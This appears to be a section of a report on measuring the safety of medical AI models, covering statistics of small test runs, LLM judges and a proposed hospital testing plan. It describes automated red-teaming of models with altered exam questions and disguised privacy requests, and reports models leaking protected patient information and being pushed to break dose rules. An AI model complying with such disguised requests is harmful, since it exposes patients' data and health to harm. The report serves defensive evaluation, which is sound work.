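General benchmarks are a poor substitute for measuring severe errors. Scores on other benchmarks explained a median of 53% of the variation in severe error rates across all the models, but only 9% among the better half.

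### What a few runs can show

A 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If an attack succeeds in all five of five runs, the lower limit is the rate at which five successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

**p⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.478**

The interval therefore runs from about 48% to 100%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had this result in the thalidomide test. The attack clearly works on them, but it could still fail slightly more than half the time.

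When a model never fails in *n* runs, the upper limit comes from the same reasoning:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025**

| Result | 95% interval | Failures in 10,000 similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 failures in 5 runs | 48–100% | 4,780–10,000 |
| 50 failures in 50 runs | 93–100% | 9,290–10,000 |
| 0 failures in 30 runs | 0–11.6% | 0–1,160 |
| 0 failures in 300 runs | 0–1.2% | 0–122 |
| 0 failures in 3,000 runs | 0–0.12% | 0–12 |

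A model with no failures in 300 test runs could still have a true failure rate of 1%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 conversations a day would have 100 failures a day if every conversation resembled the test, or one a day if only one conversation in 100 did.

#### Repeated runs of one scenario

The intervals assume that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not. A model that refuses a request for a double dose of warfarin will probably refuse the identical request again, so the second refusal adds little information. In Omar and colleagues' study of unsafe orders, ten identical runs gave the same category of answer about 80% of the time.

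A standard correction estimates how many independent runs the data are worth. If there are *N* runs in total, *m* runs of each scenario, and a correlation of *ρ* between runs of the same scenario, the effective number is:

**N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

The table applies this to 300 runs without a failure, with an invented correlation of 0.5.

| Design | Effective number of runs | Highest compatible failure rate |
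|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios, once each | 300 | 1.2% |
| 30 scenarios, 10 times each | 55 | 6.5% |
| 1 scenario, 300 times | 2 | 84% |

These limits are approximate, but they show why a tester with a fixed budget should usually write more scenarios before adding more repeats. Wu and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the 100 original cases to calculate their confidence intervals, because the altered versions of a case are not independent of each other.

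### Fixed questions and an attacker that adapts

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) automated it for medical models in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*. *Nature Health* published the study in July 2026, according to MCML (2026), a machine-learning centre in Munich.

The researchers gave 16 models questions from MedQA, which are written in the style of the US medical licensing examination. For each model, they kept 100 questions that it had answered correctly. An attacking model then altered these questions with six tools. It could reverse the question, replace the right option with a statement that no option was right, add more wrong options, insert an irrelevant story, add remarks favouring a wrong answer, or insert an impossible value such as a body temperature of 48°C. The attacking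 model read the tested model's earlier answers and tried new combinations for up to five rounds, stopping as soon as the tested model got a version wrong.

The models' median score on the original questions was 86%. Under attack, the median model failed 94% of the questions it had answered correctly, and even the most robust, o4-mini, failed 69%.

The 94% failure rate measures how often an attacker succeeded at least once in up to five attempts, not how often the models would give patients wrong answers. A constant 43% chance of success per attempt would produce the same rate over five attempts. Several of the attacker's tools also changed which answer was correct, so the model failed a new and often harder question. Reversing the question was the most effective tool, with an average success rate of 60%, but patients and doctors rarely ask which treatment is *not* the best one. Pan and colleagues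 class this tool as a test of reasoning capacity and rate its clinical plausibility as low. They give data-entry errors and misinformation from patients as examples of highly plausible threats.

Physicians who checked a sample of the altered questions judged only 86% of those with added options to be valid. The paper is also inconsistent about the remarks favouring a wrong answer. Its results section describes them as highly effective on MedQA, but its discussion describes such attacks as ineffective there.

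A second experiment was closer to ordinary use. It used 192 open-ended health questions with criteria written by physicians, such as referring the patient to an emergency department. The attacker chose a criterion that the model had met and rewrote the question once to make the model violate it. This worked 76% of the time on average against the six best models. Some of these failures might also have occurred after a harmless rewrite, so a control with harmless rewrites would make the 76% easier to interpret.

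#### The privacy rule

Only the privacy test included an explicit rule in the system prompt. Pan and colleagues wrote 81 requests that a model could not fulfil without breaching US or European privacy law. Without the rule, the models complied with 86% of them on average. With an instruction to follow privacy law in the system prompt, the rate fell to 67%.

The paper's abstract describes the 86% as leaks elicited by testing, which suggests an attack, but these leaks came from direct requests. The 67% is better evidence about instruction hierarchy, though the same system prompt also told the model to fulfil the user's request. A flat prohibition might have worked better.

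The researchers then disguised the requests, for example by adding a kind motive or a reassuring reminder about confidentiality. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant model, but it still leaked information in 59 of the 81 scenarios after all the attacks (73%, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 81%).

#### Changed answers

In the fairness test, adding one sentence to a clinical note, such as a senior doctor's opinion, changed the models' answers in 81% of cases. The attacker had seen each model's original answer and chose the sentence most likely to change it. The researchers counted any change, whether or not the new answer was worse. The result shows that the models' answers were unstable, but it does not show how often the changes would harm a patient.

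All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Their failure rates may not apply to current models, but the attacker can be rerun on any new model.

### When a model judges the replies

Human experts can't read every reply in a large test, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Its mistakes can raise or lower the measured failure rate. If *sensitivity* is the share of bad replies that the judge catches and *specificity* is the share of good replies that it passes, then:

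**true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Pan and colleagues used this correction when they tested 15 models for false medical statements. Their judge had a sensitivity of 83%, and its other published figures imply a specificity of about 80%. The correction raises the average measured rate from about 67% to 74%, the figure in the paper's summary. All the prompts had made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fail in earlier work, so neither rate applies to ordinary questions.

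An imperfect judge is much less useful when failures are rare. Suppose the medication assistant breaks its dose rule in 1% of conversations and the hospital uses a judge with the same accuracy. The judge would flag about 21% of conversations, and nearly all of those would be false alarms. A hospital that accepted that figure would think its assistant broke the rule about 20 times as often as it does.

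*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues) tested 11 models on 690 scenarios covering areas such as privacy, ethics, medical errors and bias. GPT-5 did most of the judging and was also one of the models tested. Human reviewers checked about 10% of the replies and found that the judge tended to give too much credit when sympathetic wording hid a missing safety step. For example, it might give a good score to a kind reply that didn't advise a patient with chest pain to seek urgent care.

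All the researchers work at John Snow Labs, which sells AI software for healthcare and so has a commercial interest in how hospitals evaluate models. The paper doesn't name the developer of X-BAI, the highest-scoring model.

### Averages and worst cases

Feier and colleagues argue that a model's worst replies are a better guide to safety than its average score. Their scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

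| Model | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1's lowest score was zero, a useful warning that its high average could hide. But a model's lowest score depends on a single reply, so it is a poor way to rank models by itself. Ranked this way, GPT-3.5 Turbo would be as safe as GPT-5 and safer than Claude Opus 4.1. A tester could rerun the worst scenarios to find out whether the failures persist.

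Results for each type of case are often more informative than an overall average. In a test by Cortico, GPT-6 Astra missed 14 of 640 serious cases (2.2%), but 11 of the 25 cases of pancreatic cancer (44%). If those 25 were among the 640, as they seem to have been, it missed 0.5% of the other serious cases. A hospital's average across its assistant's four rules could hide a similar weakness in one of them.

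MedGuard, a benchmark of 1,000 questions, also showed large differences between types of test. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) reports that 16 models did worse on its safety measures than on conventional medical knowledge. They scored lowest on racial equity, with an average of 0.11 and no score above 0.5. The researchers changed only a patient's sex, race or ethnicity and checked whether the model's prediction of mortality or healthcare costs stayed the same.

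This is a strict test that a model could fail without using race, simply because its estimates vary at random. Running the same case twice would reveal that variation. Average mortality also differs between men and women, so a mortality prediction that changes with the patient's sex isn't always wrong. In another part of the study, instructions to behave safely produced limited and inconsistent improvements, while the reminder in Omar and colleagues' study worked better.

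### Whether simulations exaggerate the danger

The main studies in this section differ in what they measured, and few of them tested a deployer's rule.

| Test | What counted as failure | Rule that a request opposed | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOHARM | Advice that could cause severe harm | None | Physicians rated the possible actions |
| Pan and colleagues, examination questions | A wrong answer to an altered question | None | Answer key |
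| Pan and colleagues, privacy | Disclosure of protected information | In one condition | GPT-4o |
| Feier and colleagues | A low score on seven measures of quality | None described | GPT-5, with people reviewing 10% |

Such tests probably overstate the risk. They include prompts no patient would write, and an automated attacker tries repeatedly to override the model's instructions, which most patients would never try to do. Researchers also usually test the model without the product's other safeguards, such as the fixed drug list in Utah's pilot.

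The tests also leave out things that would make failure more likely. Many use a fixed set of attacks, so they can miss weaknesses that attackers would find by revising their attempts, as the paid workers in OpenAI's experiment did. Pan and colleagues' attacker could adapt, but only with its six tools. Most medical tests don't let the model create orders or send messages, so they can't show what happens after a bad decision.

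Test settings can hide occasional failures too. Pan and colleagues set most of the models they tested to always choose the most likely next word. Deployed assistants usually choose words with some randomness, so they may sometimes fail on a prompt they passed in testing.

Feier and colleagues' scenarios each had a single exchange. This may be fairly realistic for doctors, because the physicians who used a chatbot in a trial by Wu and colleagues averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case. But a frightened patient may send many more messages.

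These errors affect different outcomes, so they don't cancel out. Leaving out the refill tool exaggerates the risk of a wrong prescription but hardly changes the estimated risk of wrong advice in the chat, which few safeguards check. For the medication assistant, published results probably overstate how often a patient would get the wrong tablets from the pharmacy, but may understate how often a persistent user could get the assistant to recommend a wrong dose.

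### A test for one hospital

The hospital could get a better estimate by testing its own assistant with the real system prompt and planned settings, comparing conversations with and without each rule. The invented figures below show how the results might look for the rule against dose changes.

| Rule in the system prompt | Patient's request | Replies with no dose change |
|---|---|---|
| No | What to do about a missed tablet | 97% |
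| No | A higher dose | 60% |
| Yes | What to do about a missed tablet | 99% |
| Yes | A higher dose | 95% |

The last two rows give a compliance ratio of 95 ÷ 99, or 0.96. Without the rule, the model often changed doses (second row), so the rule made a large difference. If that row had also been 95%, the model's general caution could have explained the good result, and the hospital would have little evidence that the assistant follows its rules.

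The hospital should pair each request for a new dose with a similar but legitimate request, such as asking what dose is on the medication list, and record how often the assistant refuses the legitimate ones. It should also test any rule that could harm a patient, such as the one that prevents a warning about ibuprofen, and count it as a failure if the assistant obeys.

#### Scenarios and attackers

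Pharmacists could write 200 scenarios based on real patient messages and run each one five times. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the 1,000 conversations would provide about as much information as 333 independent ones. If the assistant never failed, the hospital could rule out failure rates above about 1.1% for requests like these.

A separate group should try to make the model break its rules, revising the attacks after each refusal. The group should include security specialists and people who know how patients talk, and it should be able to argue for many turns, start new conversations, and plant text in test letters and leaflets. The hospital should report both the success rate per attempt and the share of attackers who eventually succeed, since the second figure may be much higher.

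#### Software and judges

The test should use invented patients and run on a full copy of the hospital's system, including the login, document search, refill tool, filters and clinician approval. For every failure, testers should record whether the patient saw the advice, whether the refill tool accepted an order, and whether a clinician approved it. These records would show the combined failure rate of the layers.

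Two pharmacists should judge whether each reply changed a dose, without knowing which version of the prompt produced it. An automated judge could sort the replies first, but the pharmacists should read everything it flags and a random sample of the rest. Even if they found no failures in a sample of 300 unflagged replies, up to 1.2% of all unflagged replies could still be failures.

The hospital should define failure before it sees any results. Cortico fixed its revised scoring rules in advance and then checked them on new cases. The first round failed on reviewer agreement and on one group of cases, failures the company might have missed if it had adjusted the rules as it went along. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, offers a 46-item checklist for medical benchmarks, which the hospital could use to review its plan.

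The results apply only to the model, prompt and software that the hospital tested, so it should repeat the test when any of these changes. Automated testing can be cheap, as Pan and colleagues' four tests cost roughly $33 to $42 per model in total. Pharmacists and skilled attackers cost far more, so the hospital could run the automated scenarios after every update and repeat the human testing before launch and after major changes.
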